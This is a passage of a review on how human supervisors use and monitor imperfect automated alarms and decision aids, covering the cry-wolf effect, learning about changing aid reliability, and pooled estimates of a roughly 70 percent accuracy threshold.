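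In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) studied these strategies over a wider range of PPVs, from 0.1 to 0.9. In their simulated chemical plant, students calculated how much of each chemical to order, earning 1.5 points for a correct order. Meanwhile, containers of the finished product passed a quality control station, where a red or green light showed whether the detector had found a fault. Students had five seconds to send each container for reworking or let it pass. They gained 2 points for a correct decision and lost 2 for either kind of error. Before the test, they practised with feedback and then saw a table of the detector's hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections.

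In the first of four experiments, 56 students had no way to check the detector. Their average response rate rose with the PPV, and looked like probability matching at least up to a PPV of 0.5. The averages were misleading because they combined people with very different strategies. By the second half of the test, the students responded to alarms as follows.

| PPV | Ignored at least 90% | Responded to at least 90% | Mixed |
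|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.7 and 0.9 | 0 | 16 | 5 |

Most students responded to all or nearly all alarms, or to almost none. This was the best strategy for earning points because they could not check whether an alarm was correct, so the students who ignored nearly all alarms at low PPVs were not making a mistake. Students with a mixed strategy usually responded to more alarms than they would have if they had matched their response rate to the PPV. At a PPV of 0.5, they responded to 66 percent of alarms. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students were reluctant to do nothing after an alarm and chose a compromise.

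Ignoring alarms also left more time for other work. Students sent more correct orders when the PPV was 0.5 or lower than when it was 0.7 or 0.9.

Students were slow to stop relying on the green light. In the group with an NPV of 0.41, most green lights were wrong, so an ideal supervisor would have sent every container for reworking. Only two of the ten students in that group came close to doing this.

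### When supervisors can check

In many control rooms, an operator who doubts an alarm can check the underlying data. Gérard and Manzey (2010), in *Are false alarms not as bad as supposed after all?*, found that access to these data reduced the cry-wolf effect. The other three experiments by Manzey and colleagues examined when access has this effect.

In one experiment, 80 students could open a menu and see an image that showed with certainty whether a container was faulty. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on their orders. In another, 60 students had to inspect two readings instead of one, and a check took about 14 seconds. The last experiment, also with 60 students, used the simple check again but added a third task, opening and closing valves in a fixed order to replace coolant. The table shows the most common response to alarms in each experiment.

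| PPV | No check | Short check | Long check | Short check, third task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Ignore | Check | Check | Ignore |
| 0.3 | Ignore | Check | Check | Check |
| 0.5 | Divided | Check | Check | Check |
| 0.7 | Respond | Check | Check | Respond |
| 0.9 | Respond | Respond | Respond | Respond |

When students could make a short check, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Of the 32 students whose alarms had a PPV of 0.1 or 0.3, only two ignored more than half of them, and none ignored 90 percent. Students made the right decision after 98 percent of alarms when the PPV was 0.1 but after only 82 percent when it was 0.7, because those with the more reliable alarms accepted more of them without checking.

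Manzey and colleagues had expected students to check mainly at medium PPVs, where an alarm leaves the most doubt. A student who ignores an alarm with a PPV of 0.1 runs the same 10 percent risk of error as one who accepts an alarm with a PPV of 0.9. Students often risked acting on a false alarm but rarely risked missing a fault, even though they lost the same number of points for either error. Perhaps the story about a chemical plant made misses seem more serious. Manzey and colleagues also suggest that people may find it more acceptable to be wrong by following an aid than by ignoring it.

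They describe the checking at low PPVs as "over-checking", but a rough calculation supports this only for the worst alarms. At a PPV of 0.1, the detector gave about 42 alarms per 100 containers, of which 4 were true. Checking all the alarms instead of ignoring them all would turn four 2-point losses into 2-point gains, a benefit of 16 points. Across the three groups with the lowest PPVs, students sent about 14 fewer orders per block than in the experiment without checks, and so lost about 21 points. At a PPV of 0.3, about 14 alarms per 100 containers were true, so checking them all would gain about 58 points, well above the 21 lost.

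When the check took longer, students checked alarms somewhat less often, but only three of the 60 ignored more than 80 percent of them. The longer check had a larger effect on how often students checked green lights.

Adding a third task changed the students' behavior more. They now ignored most alarms when the PPV was 0.1, and three of the 12 students in that group ignored more than 90 percent of them. At a PPV of 0.7, students usually responded without checking. They also relied more on green lights. When the NPV was 0.93, they checked about 9 percent of them, compared with about 40 percent when they had only two tasks. These results agree with an earlier finding by Bliss and Dunn (2000) that a heavier workload strengthens the cry-wolf effect.

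Being able to check alarms thus protects against the cry-wolf effect only if supervisors have time to do so, and checking takes time from their other work. Wiczorek and Manzey write in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* that ignoring alarms endangers safety, while checking them all reduces productivity.

Outside the laboratory, supervisors might check alarms more often than these students did when the PPV is high. Responding to a false alarm took the students only a couple of clicks, whereas shutting down part of a real plant is expensive, so supervisors there have more reason to check first. But real checks rarely show for certain whether an alarm is true, which makes them less useful.

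### Are compliance and reliance independent?

In all four chemical plant experiments, students' responses to alarms followed the PPV and their responses to silence followed the NPV. When the PPV was 0.1 and the NPV was 0.98, nine out of ten alarms were false, yet students who could run a short check almost never did so after a green light. If false alarms had damaged their trust in the whole detector, they should have checked at least some green lights. Schuler also found that participants adapted to PPV and NPV separately.

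Other experiments contradict this. One is the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues. In another, by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, students looked for a digit in a blurry image. False alarms again reduced reliance, but misses did not reliably reduce compliance. In an experiment by Rice (2009), both kinds of error affected both responses, though each mainly affected the one that Meyer's distinction predicts.

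Dixon and colleagues proposed three reasons why false alarms might reduce reliance, including that alarms grab attention, so an aid with many false alarms interrupts people more often. They also suggested that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so people may conclude that the aid is generally bad without considering which errors it makes. But in the blurry-image experiment, a red or green frame appeared with every image and participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. False alarms were therefore no easier to notice than misses, but they still reduced reliance.

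The third possible reason is that people look at the gauge in advance so that they can judge an alarm more quickly when it comes. Dixon and colleagues doubted this because students with the false-alarm-prone aid took longer to respond. The longer times don't rule this out, since students who had to verify alarms would be slower than those who could trust them, even if they had looked at the gauge in advance. The experiment also made preparation worthwhile. Students had to work out a new permitted range each time, and they could be almost certain that they would soon need to read the gauge, because the aid sounded in 72 of 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Dixon and colleagues found the same poor tracking in trials where no alarm came, but students could not have known in advance which trials those would be.

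If this explanation is right, distrust of the aid's silence was not why the students looked at the gauge. Their answers suggest the same. When the aid stayed silent and nothing was wrong, they correctly reported no failure 92 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as students with the perfect aid. So false alarms clearly shifted their attention but did not necessarily change what they believed about silence. However, preparation can't explain the blurry-image result, because the students in that experiment had only one task.

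People may also worry more about misses than about false alarms. If so, any doubt about the aid, whichever error caused it, would make them more careful when it is silent. This would help explain why false alarms reduce reliance more often than misses reduce compliance.

People's responses to alarms and to silence therefore seem unlikely to be completely independent, but a single level of trust also seems unlikely to govern both. In the gauge experiment, students responded to alarms at full speed even though their aid had missed four out of five failures. They would hardly have done so if they distrusted everything it indicated. Dixon and colleagues are more cautious, and note that a one-sided effect like theirs cannot rule out a single underlying process. People probably separate the two responses best under the conditions in the chemical plant, where students had seen exact counts of the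 detector's errors and had to open a menu to check. A pilot who knows only that an alert is often wrong, and who can check the gauges at a glance, is more likely to keep looking at them when the alert is silent.

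## Experiments in which the aid gets better or worse

The students in the chemical plant experiment saw a table of their detector's hits and errors before the test began, and the detector stayed the same throughout. Most supervisors have no such table and must infer an aid's accuracy from its record, and that accuracy may change without notice. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, list noisy sensors, cyberattacks and changes in the surroundings among the causes of such changes. Bad weather, for example, can make an air traffic control aid less reliable.

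Such changes are hard to spot. When an aid's accuracy falls from 90 to 80 percent, its error rate doubles, but that adds only one error in every ten cases. Over 20 cases, a supervisor should expect two errors from the better aid and four from the worse one. By chance, however, the better aid will make four or more errors in 13 percent of such runs, and the worse one will make two or fewer in 21 percent. A supervisor who counted perfectly and wanted at most a 5 percent risk of either mistake (suspecting a sound aid or missing the decline) would need about

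n = [1.645 × (√(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.8 × 0.2)) / 0.1]² = 133 cases

Here 1.645 is the z-value that cuts off 5 percent of the bell curve. A fall from 75 to 65 percent takes about 224 cases to detect, because the aid already made frequent errors and their number varies more. A fall from 90 to 85 percent takes about 467 cases.

These figures count only cases in which the supervisor learns whether the aid was right. Someone who checks one case in four would need about 530 cases to notice the fall from 90 to 80 percent. Misses are especially easy to overlook, because a supervisor who trusts the aid when it gives no alert never looks at the evidence that would reveal them.

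The supervisor also has to decide how much of the aid's record to consider. If an aid was right in 90 percent of 1,000 cases and then in 60 percent of the next 100, it has still been right in 87 percent of all cases. Someone who considers only the last ten cases will notice the change much sooner, but will also often mistake chance variation for a change.

### Learning from feedback after every case

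Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, studied how people respond when an aid's accuracy changes. Students sorted ships on a map into six types, following written rules. They gave their own answer and their confidence in it, then saw the aid's answer and accepted or rejected it. Afterward they learned the correct answer and estimated how likely the aid was to be right about the next ship. Nobody told them when the aid's accuracy changed.

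In one experiment, the aid was right 75 percent of the time for one group. For two other groups, its accuracy switched between 95 and 55 percent every 40 ships, starting high for one group and low for the other. Over the full 160 ships, the aid was right 75 percent of the time for all three groups. In the other experiment, the aid was 90 percent accurate for 40 ships, fell to 70, 50 or 30 percent for the next 40, and returned to 90 percent for the last 80. In a separate experiment by the same researchers, the aid began at 60 or 90 percent and moved to 75 percent after 40 ships.

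Students' estimates moved towards the aid's true accuracy in all three experiments but did not fully catch up with it. In at least some groups, they also started too low. In the experiment with a temporary drop, the experimenters told students that the aid had been right 90 percent of the time, yet the starting estimates that best fit their answers averaged 77 to 84 percent. The slider students used may have caused part of this shortfall by pulling their estimates towards the middle, because it returned to 50 percent before every answer.

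Students also reacted strongly to whether the aid had just been right or wrong. To find out how they could be both slow to learn and quick to react, Strickland and colleagues fitted several learning models to the answers of 240 students. Two of these models use the delta rule, in which a person corrects the previous estimate by a fixed fraction of the latest surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

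The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. The model that fitted best overall runs two such rules at once, one with a low learning rate and one with a high rate. It uses the low-rate estimate unless the two estimates differ by more than a threshold, and then it switches to the high-rate estimate.

In the group whose aid started at 90 percent accuracy and fell to 75 percent, the average learning rates were 0.03 for the slow estimate and 0.35 for the fast one, and the average threshold was 0.31. Suppose a person with these values thinks the aid is right 90 percent of the time. After one error, the person's estimate falls only to 87 percent. After a second error in a row, the person switches to the fast estimate, which is 38 percent. If the aid is right about the next ship, the person's estimate returns to 85 percent. The slow estimate needs 23 cases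 to cover half the distance to a new level of accuracy, so a person who overreacts to two errors in a row can still underreact to a lasting decline.

Reacting to the latest outcome makes sense if errors tend to cluster, as they might during a cyberattack. Errors did not cluster in these experiments, because the researchers had fixed the number of correct answers in each block. The aid was therefore slightly more likely to be right after an error.

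The two-rate model did not describe everyone. In the group whose aid fell from 90 to 70 percent and then recovered, a model with no learning fitted best for 47 percent of the students who could be classified. Some of them may not have been trying, but keeping the same estimate throughout is also a reasonable response to a dip that lasts only 40 cases and is hard to tell from bad luck.

Hutchinson and colleagues found that students accepted the aid's advice more often when they thought the aid was more accurate than they were. This supports the theory that people weigh trust in an aid against confidence in themselves, though Wiczorek and Meyer found little evidence for it in their simulated factory. Hutchinson and colleagues also found that a period of low accuracy caused students' estimates of accuracy and their acceptance of advice to diverge, so a supervisor's opinion of a recently faulty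 aid may not reliably predict whether the supervisor will accept its advice.

### Recovering from a bad start

Hutchinson and colleagues also found that students who had experienced a period when the aid performed poorly gave lower estimates of its accuracy later, when it was performing well again. Slow learning alone could produce this effect, even if people give successes and errors equal weight. If a person with a learning rate of 0.03 starts with an estimate of 95 percent, the estimate will still be 67 percent after 40 cases with an aid that is right 55 percent of the time. After another 40 cases with the aid right 95 percent of the time, it will have risen only to 87 percent.

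Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues provide clearer evidence of an unequal response in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*. They asked 98 people online whether pictures made of blue and orange squares were mostly blue or orange, with the help of an aid. The aid's accuracy changed by ten percentage points every 50 pictures, rising from 50 to 100 percent for one group and falling from 100 to 50 percent for the other. They warned participants that accuracy might vary from place to place but gave them no feedback.

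Trust fell as the aid got worse, but it also fell in the group whose aid started at 50 percent and improved. In a second experiment, where the aid improved from 70 to 100 percent, trust rose. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to regain after people have used a poor aid, and that people should start using an aid only once it is reliable enough. The two groups with improving aids took part in different experiments, so differences between the participants may explain some of the contrast.

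Without feedback, people can judge an aid only by how often it agrees with them, and that is weak evidence when they find the task difficult. If a person is right with probability q, the aid is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, then they agree with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

A person who is right 60 percent of the time will agree on 50 percent of pictures with an aid that guesses at random, and on 60 percent with a perfect aid. For a person who is right 90 percent of the time, the figures are 50 and 90 percent. This larger difference may be why the aid's accuracy influenced trust more when participants were more confident in their own ability, assuming that the confident participants were better at the task.

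### How checking changes over a session

Supervisors' behaviour can change even when the aid doesn't. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 students use the same aid for 100 trials of the simulated drone task. They did not tell the students that the aid had a PPV of 0.70 and an NPV of 0.84, but they gave them feedback on their performance after each trial. The table shows how the students' behaviour changed over the session.

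| | Trials 1–25 | Trials 26–50 | Trials 51–75 | Trials 76–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms followed without checking | 29% | 42% | 53% | 54% |
| Silences followed without checking | 44% | 57% | 63% | 65% |
| Students who did so after over 90% of alarms | 4 | 8 | 15 | 16 |
| Students who did so after over 90% of silences | 8 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Tracking score | 156 | 182 | 200 | 202 |
| Detection score | 102 | 99 | 100 | 99 |

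At first, the share of the aid's advice that students followed without checking was much lower than the share that was correct. By the end, the average rates of following without checking had moved closer to the aid's predictive values, which looks like probability matching. But the averages hid a split between students, as in the chemical plant experiment. By the last quarter, 16 students followed nearly every alarm without checking and 15 almost never did. Schuler and Yang call the second group's behaviour extreme disuse, but their measure also counts students who used the aid to decide when to look, checking every alarm and then acting on the true ones.

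Students were probably right to check less. A correct detection earned at most 5 points, so checking an alarm that had a 70 percent chance of being true could gain a student at most 1.5 points. Checking when the aid gave no alarm could gain at most 0.8. To check, students had to leave the tracking task, which was worth up to 10 points per trial. As they checked less, their detection score stayed about the same and their tracking score rose by 29 percent, though some of that rise may have come from practice with the joystick.

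Schuler separately compared people who knew the aid's predictive values with people who had to learn them. Those who knew the values adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster, perhaps because feedback after every trial made knowing them less useful. The feedback also let students who had stopped checking find out when the aid had made a mistake. Without feedback, a supervisor who stops checking also loses a way to find out about the aid's mistakes.

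### Small losses of accuracy

In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked how large a decline in an aid's accuracy has to be before people report it. They reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was right 75 or 90 percent of the time. Participants usually had 60 training cases to get used to the aid. Over the next 100 cases, its accuracy either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower. Participants checked the aid's individual verdicts and pressed a "Failure" button as soon as they thought its accuracy had fallen permanently. Each person did this 12 times, with aids that made either false alarms or misses.

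The model that Tan and colleagues fitted to these reports implies the following chances that a typical participant would have pressed the button.

| Loss of accuracy | From 75%, within 40 cases | From 75%, within 100 cases | From 90%, within 40 cases | From 90%, within 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 31% | 2% | 9% |
| 5 points | 21% | 68% | 13% | 55% |
| 10 points | 49% | 91% | 53% | 94% |

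Most people noticed a 10-point loss by the end of 100 cases, but only about half noticed it within 40. A 5-point loss from 90 percent often went unreported even after 100 cases. For the 5-point loss, someone one standard deviation more inclined to report than average would have pressed the button 89 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for someone one standard deviation less inclined.

Tan and colleagues summarise these results with a threshold, the drop in reliability at which a typical participant has a 50 percent chance of reporting a failure. After 100 cases, the threshold was 2.5 percentage points for the aid that started at 75 percent and 4.6 percentage points for the one that started at 90 percent. They suggest that people used to a very reliable aid dismiss early errors as chance.

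People were better at telling a decline from no decline when the aid started at 90 percent, as one would expect. A 5-point loss increases errors by half for an aid that is right 90 percent of the time, but only by a fifth for one that is right 75 percent of the time. The threshold was lower for the weaker aid because people reported failures more readily whether or not there was one (a more liberal criterion, in signal detection terms), including 31 percent of the time when nothing had changed.

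It would also be hard to do much better than these participants. Suppose errors occur at random and someone counts them perfectly over 100 cases, choosing a cutoff that makes both kinds of mistake equally common. For a 5-point loss, this person would still be wrong about 22 percent of the time if the aid started at 90 percent and 29 percent if it started at 75. The typical participant's average for the two kinds of mistake was about 27 and 31 percent. People who are looking for a decline may therefore miss small ones mainly because the evidence is thin. (If the experimenters spaced the errors more evenly than chance would, a perfect counter could do better than this.)

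The reanalysis pools false alarms and misses, so it does not show whether people notice a rise in false alarms sooner than a rise in misses. Participants also checked the aid's verdicts throughout, which would make misses easier to find than in a job where people look only after an alarm.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

A much larger decline went mostly unnoticed in a medical experiment. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. Eighteen of the participants were students, and only 11 were experienced doctors. The instructions described the AI as 96 percent accurate, but the researchers had edited its answers so that they were correct for 90 percent of the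 first ten recordings, 60 percent of the second ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none of the last ten.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half judged first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Schlicker and colleagues expected judging first to help people override wrong answers.

In the first block, participants judged 81 percent of the recordings correctly, which was worse than the AI alone. In the next two blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people judging without it. In the last block, every answer from the AI was wrong, and participants judged 58 percent of the recordings correctly, accepting the AI's wrong answer for the other 42 percent.

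The group that judged first provided that comparison. The accuracy of their initial answers did not reliably change over the four blocks, so tiredness or harder recordings probably don't explain the decline. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong, but this did not noticeably harm the initial answers either. Accuracy fell when participants changed their answers after seeing the AI's.

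Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall. In the last block, people who judged first were right 52 percent of the time, against 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The effect of judging first differed reliably between blocks, but the gap in the last block is uncertain. With 24 people per group and large differences between individuals, its standard error is about 7 percentage points, so chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 13. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that judging first protects against a failing AI, but much weaker reason to think it reduces accuracy.

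Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned on their own that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said it had become less reliable, 10 of them from the group that saw the AI's answer first. Average trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Participants lost confidence in themselves before they lost trust in the AI. The group that judged first became less confident in its initial answers, even though those answers were as accurate as before.

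Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96 percent led participants to doubt their own judgement instead of the AI's. For a single case, that would be reasonable. Suppose a doctor is right 80 percent of the time, believes the AI is right 96 percent of the time, and disagrees with it about a recording. If their errors are independent, the chance that the AI is the one who is right is

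(0.96 × 0.20) / (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) = 0.86

A long run of disagreements is stronger evidence than a single one that the AI has gotten worse. This doctor should expect to disagree with a 96 percent accurate AI on about two in ten recordings. In the last block, they would disagree on about eight in ten, which would happen by chance in about one in 5,000 such blocks if the AI were 96 percent accurate. To notice this, the doctor would have to consider the recordings together, but the task presented them one at a time and asked for a decision on each.

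### Why people noticed some declines and missed others

The typical participant in the scratch experiment usually noticed a loss of 10 points, while most participants in the heart-sound experiment did not mention a loss of 90. The experiments differed in several ways that could explain this.

| Experiment | Accuracy of the aid | Cases at each level | Source of information about errors | Warning of possible change |
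|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson and colleagues, swings | 95% and 55%, alternating | 40 | Feedback after every case | No |
| Rittenberg and colleagues | 50% to 100%, or the reverse | 50 | Own judgement | Yes |
| Tan and colleagues | 75% or 90%, then 0, 5 or 10 points lower | 100 | Own checks | Yes, participants had to report it |
| Schlicker and colleagues | 90%, 60%, 50%, 0% | 10 | Own judgement | No |

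The participants who inspected screens knew that a decline was possible and were asked to report it, so they had a reason to keep count. They had also just seen the aid working normally, whereas the physicians had only an advertised figure and ten recordings to go on. A scratch on a screen is probably also easier to verify than a heart murmur, which would make it clearer whether the person or the aid was wrong when they disagreed.

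Feedback removes that doubt, but Hutchinson and colleagues' students were still slow to adjust their estimates, even though they learned after every ship whether the aid had been right. A supervisor who learns of an error still has to work out whether errors have become more common. Schlicker and colleagues propose giving part of this job to hospitals and developers, who can track results over many more patients than one doctor sees.

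None of these experiments compared students with professionals on the same task. Experience made no difference to the results among the participants who classified heart sounds, but only 11 of them were experienced doctors, so the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage. Accuracy changed in steps in all the experiments, so none tested a slow drift. Most participants did not report the change when the AI's accuracy fell from 50 percent to zero between one recording and the next, even though a sudden change should be easier to notice than a gradual one of the same size.

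## What pooled studies say about a 70 percent threshold

How much an unnoticed decline in an aid's accuracy matters depends on how far accuracy can fall before the supervisor would do better without the aid. The best-known estimate of that threshold is about 70 percent, from *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007), which pooled earlier experiments.

They compared people who had an imperfect aid with people who had the same raw evidence but no aid, and used only experiments in which participants knew that the aid made mistakes. According to Schuler, this gave them 35 comparisons from 20 studies, but Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) count 16 studies in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

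Wickens and Dixon scored a comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons scored 2 or −2 because the aid was significantly better or worse than another aid that already differed from the baseline. They then fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aid's accuracy, which explained 41 percent of the variance. The line crossed zero at 70 percent accuracy, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 63 to 77. Below that point, an aid was more likely to harm performance than to improve it.

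People with poor aids also tended to protect their other work, so the cost fell mainly on the detection task. (The gauge experiment, where tracking suffered badly, is an exception.)

An ideal supervisor never does worse with an aid, so the crossover describes how people use aids, not the point at which an aid's verdicts become worthless. When signals are present in half of cases, an aid with a neutral criterion that is right 70 percent of the time has a d′ of 1.05. That is almost the same as the d′ of the detector in Schuler's table, which would help an ideal supervisor a little. According to Wickens and Colcombe, people depend on an aid less as it gets worse, but below an accuracy of about 75 percent they may keep depending on it when they would do better to ignore it.

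### A second estimate

The earlier method scored comparisons by statistical significance, which depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect, so Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with Cohen's d. This is the difference between average performance with and without the aid, divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. One helicopter experiment in their data would have scored 0 under the earlier method because its effect of 0.97 was not significant, while a simulated air traffic experiment with a smaller but significant effect of 0.43 would have scored 1.

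They kept nine of the earlier studies, dropped those without a usable unaided baseline and added three, for a total of 34 comparisons from 12 studies. The line that fitted best was

d = 7.11 × accuracy − 4.64

The line fitted to the pooled studies crosses zero at 65 percent accuracy. It predicts a small loss at 60 percent (d = −0.37) and a fairly large gain at 75 percent (d = 0.69).

The second estimate is close to the first but very uncertain. When Rein and colleagues resampled their data a million times, the 95 percent interval for the crossover ran from 39 to 72 percent. This interval is probably too narrow, because many comparisons came from the same experiment and the resampling treated them as separate. Accuracy explained only 24 percent of the variance, and 13 percent after the researchers removed two extreme results from a single visual search study.

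A bigger problem is that all nine comparisons in which people did worse with the aid come from two studies by the same research group: the drone experiments by Dixon and Wickens and the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues. Without those two studies, there is no crossover. They are also the only studies in the pool that tested aids less than 67 percent accurate. The effects that Rein and colleagues list have the following averages.

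| Studies | Accuracy of the aid | Comparisons | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone and gauge | 60–64% | 8 | −0.94 |
| Drone | 80% | 2 | −0.18 |
| All others | 67–75% | 10 | 1.23 |
| All others | 78–98% | 14 | 1.68 |

Without the two extreme results, the last average falls to 0.94, below the average for the less accurate aids in the row above. So there is little sign outside the drone and gauge experiments that more accurate aids helped more.

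Participants in the drone and gauge experiments also had other work to do, unlike those in most of the other experiments. In the 19 of 34 comparisons where detection was the only task, people always did better with the aid, though sometimes only slightly. The drone pilots got no benefit even from an aid that was 80 percent accurate. The fitted line therefore partly compares busy people who had weak aids with less busy people who had better ones, so workload may explain much of the apparent effect of accuracy.

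Single-task experiments outside the pool don't fit a fixed threshold either. Bartlett and McCarley's participants made nearly ideal use of an aid that was right 60 percent of the time, so it could have done little to harm their performance. Wiczorek and Meyer's students did worse with an aid that was right 70 percent of the time than they had without one.

### Accuracy depends on which silences count

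Rein and colleagues wanted a threshold because the US aviation administration was considering whether to show alerts from Conflict Probe on the radar controller's screen. Conflict Probe, an aid that air traffic controllers already had, predicted up to 20 minutes ahead which aircraft would pass within five nautical miles and 1,000 feet of each other. Controllers generally thought it gave too many false alerts, and showing its alerts on the radar screen might distract them.

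Engineers had tested improved versions on about 17,000 encounters, based on recorded traffic around Washington. An encounter was any pair of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other. Counting every encounter, the best version was 96 percent accurate. But no controller would worry about two aircraft 24 miles apart, so the aid tells them nothing by staying silent about such a pair. If justified silences don't count at all, accuracy is

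hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

and the best version scored 19 percent. Conflict Probe was thus either far above the threshold or far below it. Rein and colleagues concluded that controllers would have to help decide which encounters should count.

The pooled experiments differ in whether they count correct silences toward accuracy. The drone aid that Rein and colleagues list as 64 percent accurate caught 94 percent of failures and had a PPV of 67 percent. For every 100 failures, that means 94 hits, 6 misses and about 46 false alarms. The 64 percent is 94 out of those 146 events, which leaves out the time the aid was correctly silent. The 60 percent figure in the gauge experiment includes correct silences. The two studies that determine where the line crosses zero therefore measured accuracy differently.

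Counting every case in which an aid gives no alert also makes the aid look better than it is when signals are rare. For one aid in the pool, signals were present in only about 5 percent of cases, and the aid was 95 percent accurate even though it caught just 40 percent of the signals.

Aids with the same accuracy also differed widely in positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that were correct. St. John and Manes tested a 75 percent accurate aid with a PPV of 0.23, and Rovira and Parasuraman tested one with a PPV of 0.75. The aid with the lower PPV helped more (effects of 1.84 and 1.02, against 0.49), perhaps because the participants were doing a visual search, where even a doubtful alarm can suggest where to look and a glance may be enough to check it.

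Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between benefit and either PPV or hit rate across the pool. A higher false alarm rate was associated with less benefit in the full pool, but with more benefit after they removed four influential comparisons. These results are weak evidence that PPV doesn't matter, because the studies differed in too many other ways, including how easily participants could check an alarm, for so few comparisons to isolate the effect of PPV.

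### When people stop checking

Schuler's meta-analysis of 22 studies also produced a figure near 70 percent, but for how people use an aid rather than how well they perform. Participants in every study had at least two tasks, and Schuler again counted blind following and checking separately.

| Response | Articles | Average rate | Change for each 10-point rise in PPV or NPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow an alarm blindly | 12 | 44% | +7.4 points |
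| Check an alarm | 3 | 59% | −5.2 points |
| Follow a silence blindly | 9 | 60% | +8.9 points |
| Check a silence | 2 | 35% | −9.0 points |

(The rates for following and checking come from different sets of studies, so they need not add up to 100 percent or less.)

People followed the aid's verdicts more and checked them less when the verdicts were more likely to be correct. When following blindly, they seemed slightly more sensitive to negative predictive value (NPV, the share of all-clears that are correct) than to positive predictive value (PPV, the share of alarms that are correct), but that difference could easily be due to chance. People became more likely to follow the aid blindly than to check it once PPV rose above about 70 percent or NPV rose above about 60 percent.

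Schuler notes that the crossing point for alarms is close to Wickens and Dixon's threshold, and suggests that people are right to check when using the aid does more harm than good. The match is probably a coincidence. Wickens and Dixon's 70 percent refers to overall accuracy, while Schuler's figure is the share of alarms that are correct (PPV). An aid can be above one threshold and well below the other, as St. John and Manes's aid was. The line for checking alarms is also based on only 21 data points from three articles, and the line for checking silences on 20 points from two.

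The PPV at which a supervisor should stop checking alarms depends on what a check costs. In the earlier example, where a needless response cost 10 and a check cost 3, it was 0.70. It would be 0.90 if a check cost 1, and 0.50 if a check cost 5. The students in the chemical plant adjusted in the same direction, checking fewer alarms once they had a third task.

A straight line fitted to many studies can also obscure how sharply people react within one of them. In Gérard and Manzey's experiment, blind compliance fell by roughly 25 percent when the PPV dropped from 90 to 70 percent. Blind reliance fell by as much when the NPV dropped only from 98 to 93 percent. Gérard and Manzey attributed this stronger reaction to the NPV to a wish to avoid misses. Schuler's pooled slopes, 0.74 for following alarms and 0.89 for following silences, show little of this difference.

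### Gains from right verdicts, losses from wrong ones

Whether an aid helps overall depends on how much its right verdicts improve the supervisor's accuracy and how much its wrong ones reduce it. If g is the gain when the aid is right and l is the loss when it is wrong, the two balance at an accuracy of

crossover = l / (g + l)

If an aid begins to help only when it is right more than 70 percent of the time, a wrong verdict does about 2.3 times as much harm as a right one does good. There is no reason to expect this ratio to be the same for everyone.

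| Accuracy alone | When the aid is right | When the aid is wrong | Crossover | With a 70% aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 30% | 60% | 65% |
| 75% | 87.5% | 37.5% | 75% | 72.5% |
| 90% | 95% | 45% | 90% | 80% |

The same aid helps the weakest supervisor and harms the other two. Someone who is right 90 percent of the time has little to gain from good advice and a lot to lose from bad advice. Better strategies lower the crossover, but it can still depend on skill. If the aid reports the strength of its evidence and supervisors give it the same weight as their own, the crossover is 58 percent for someone who is right 69 percent of the time alone, and 73 percent for someone who is right 93 percent of the time. (These figures assume independent errors, neutral criteria and signals in half of cases.)

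Most participants in the pooled studies were not experts. Rein and colleagues warn that experienced controllers already perform so well that even an aid that is 80 or 90 percent accurate might make their performance worse. This is plausible, but the only air traffic control study they identify in their pool does not support it. In that study, certified controllers did about as well with a 67 percent accurate aid as without one, and better with a 75 percent accurate aid.

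Low skill doesn't guarantee a low crossover, because beginners may also lose more when the aid is wrong. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a 2026 paper on finding collapsed lungs in X-rays, contrasts two earlier studies. The most junior readers improved most with AI in one study, while inexperienced readers were the most easily misled by it in the other.

### How much damage wrong advice does

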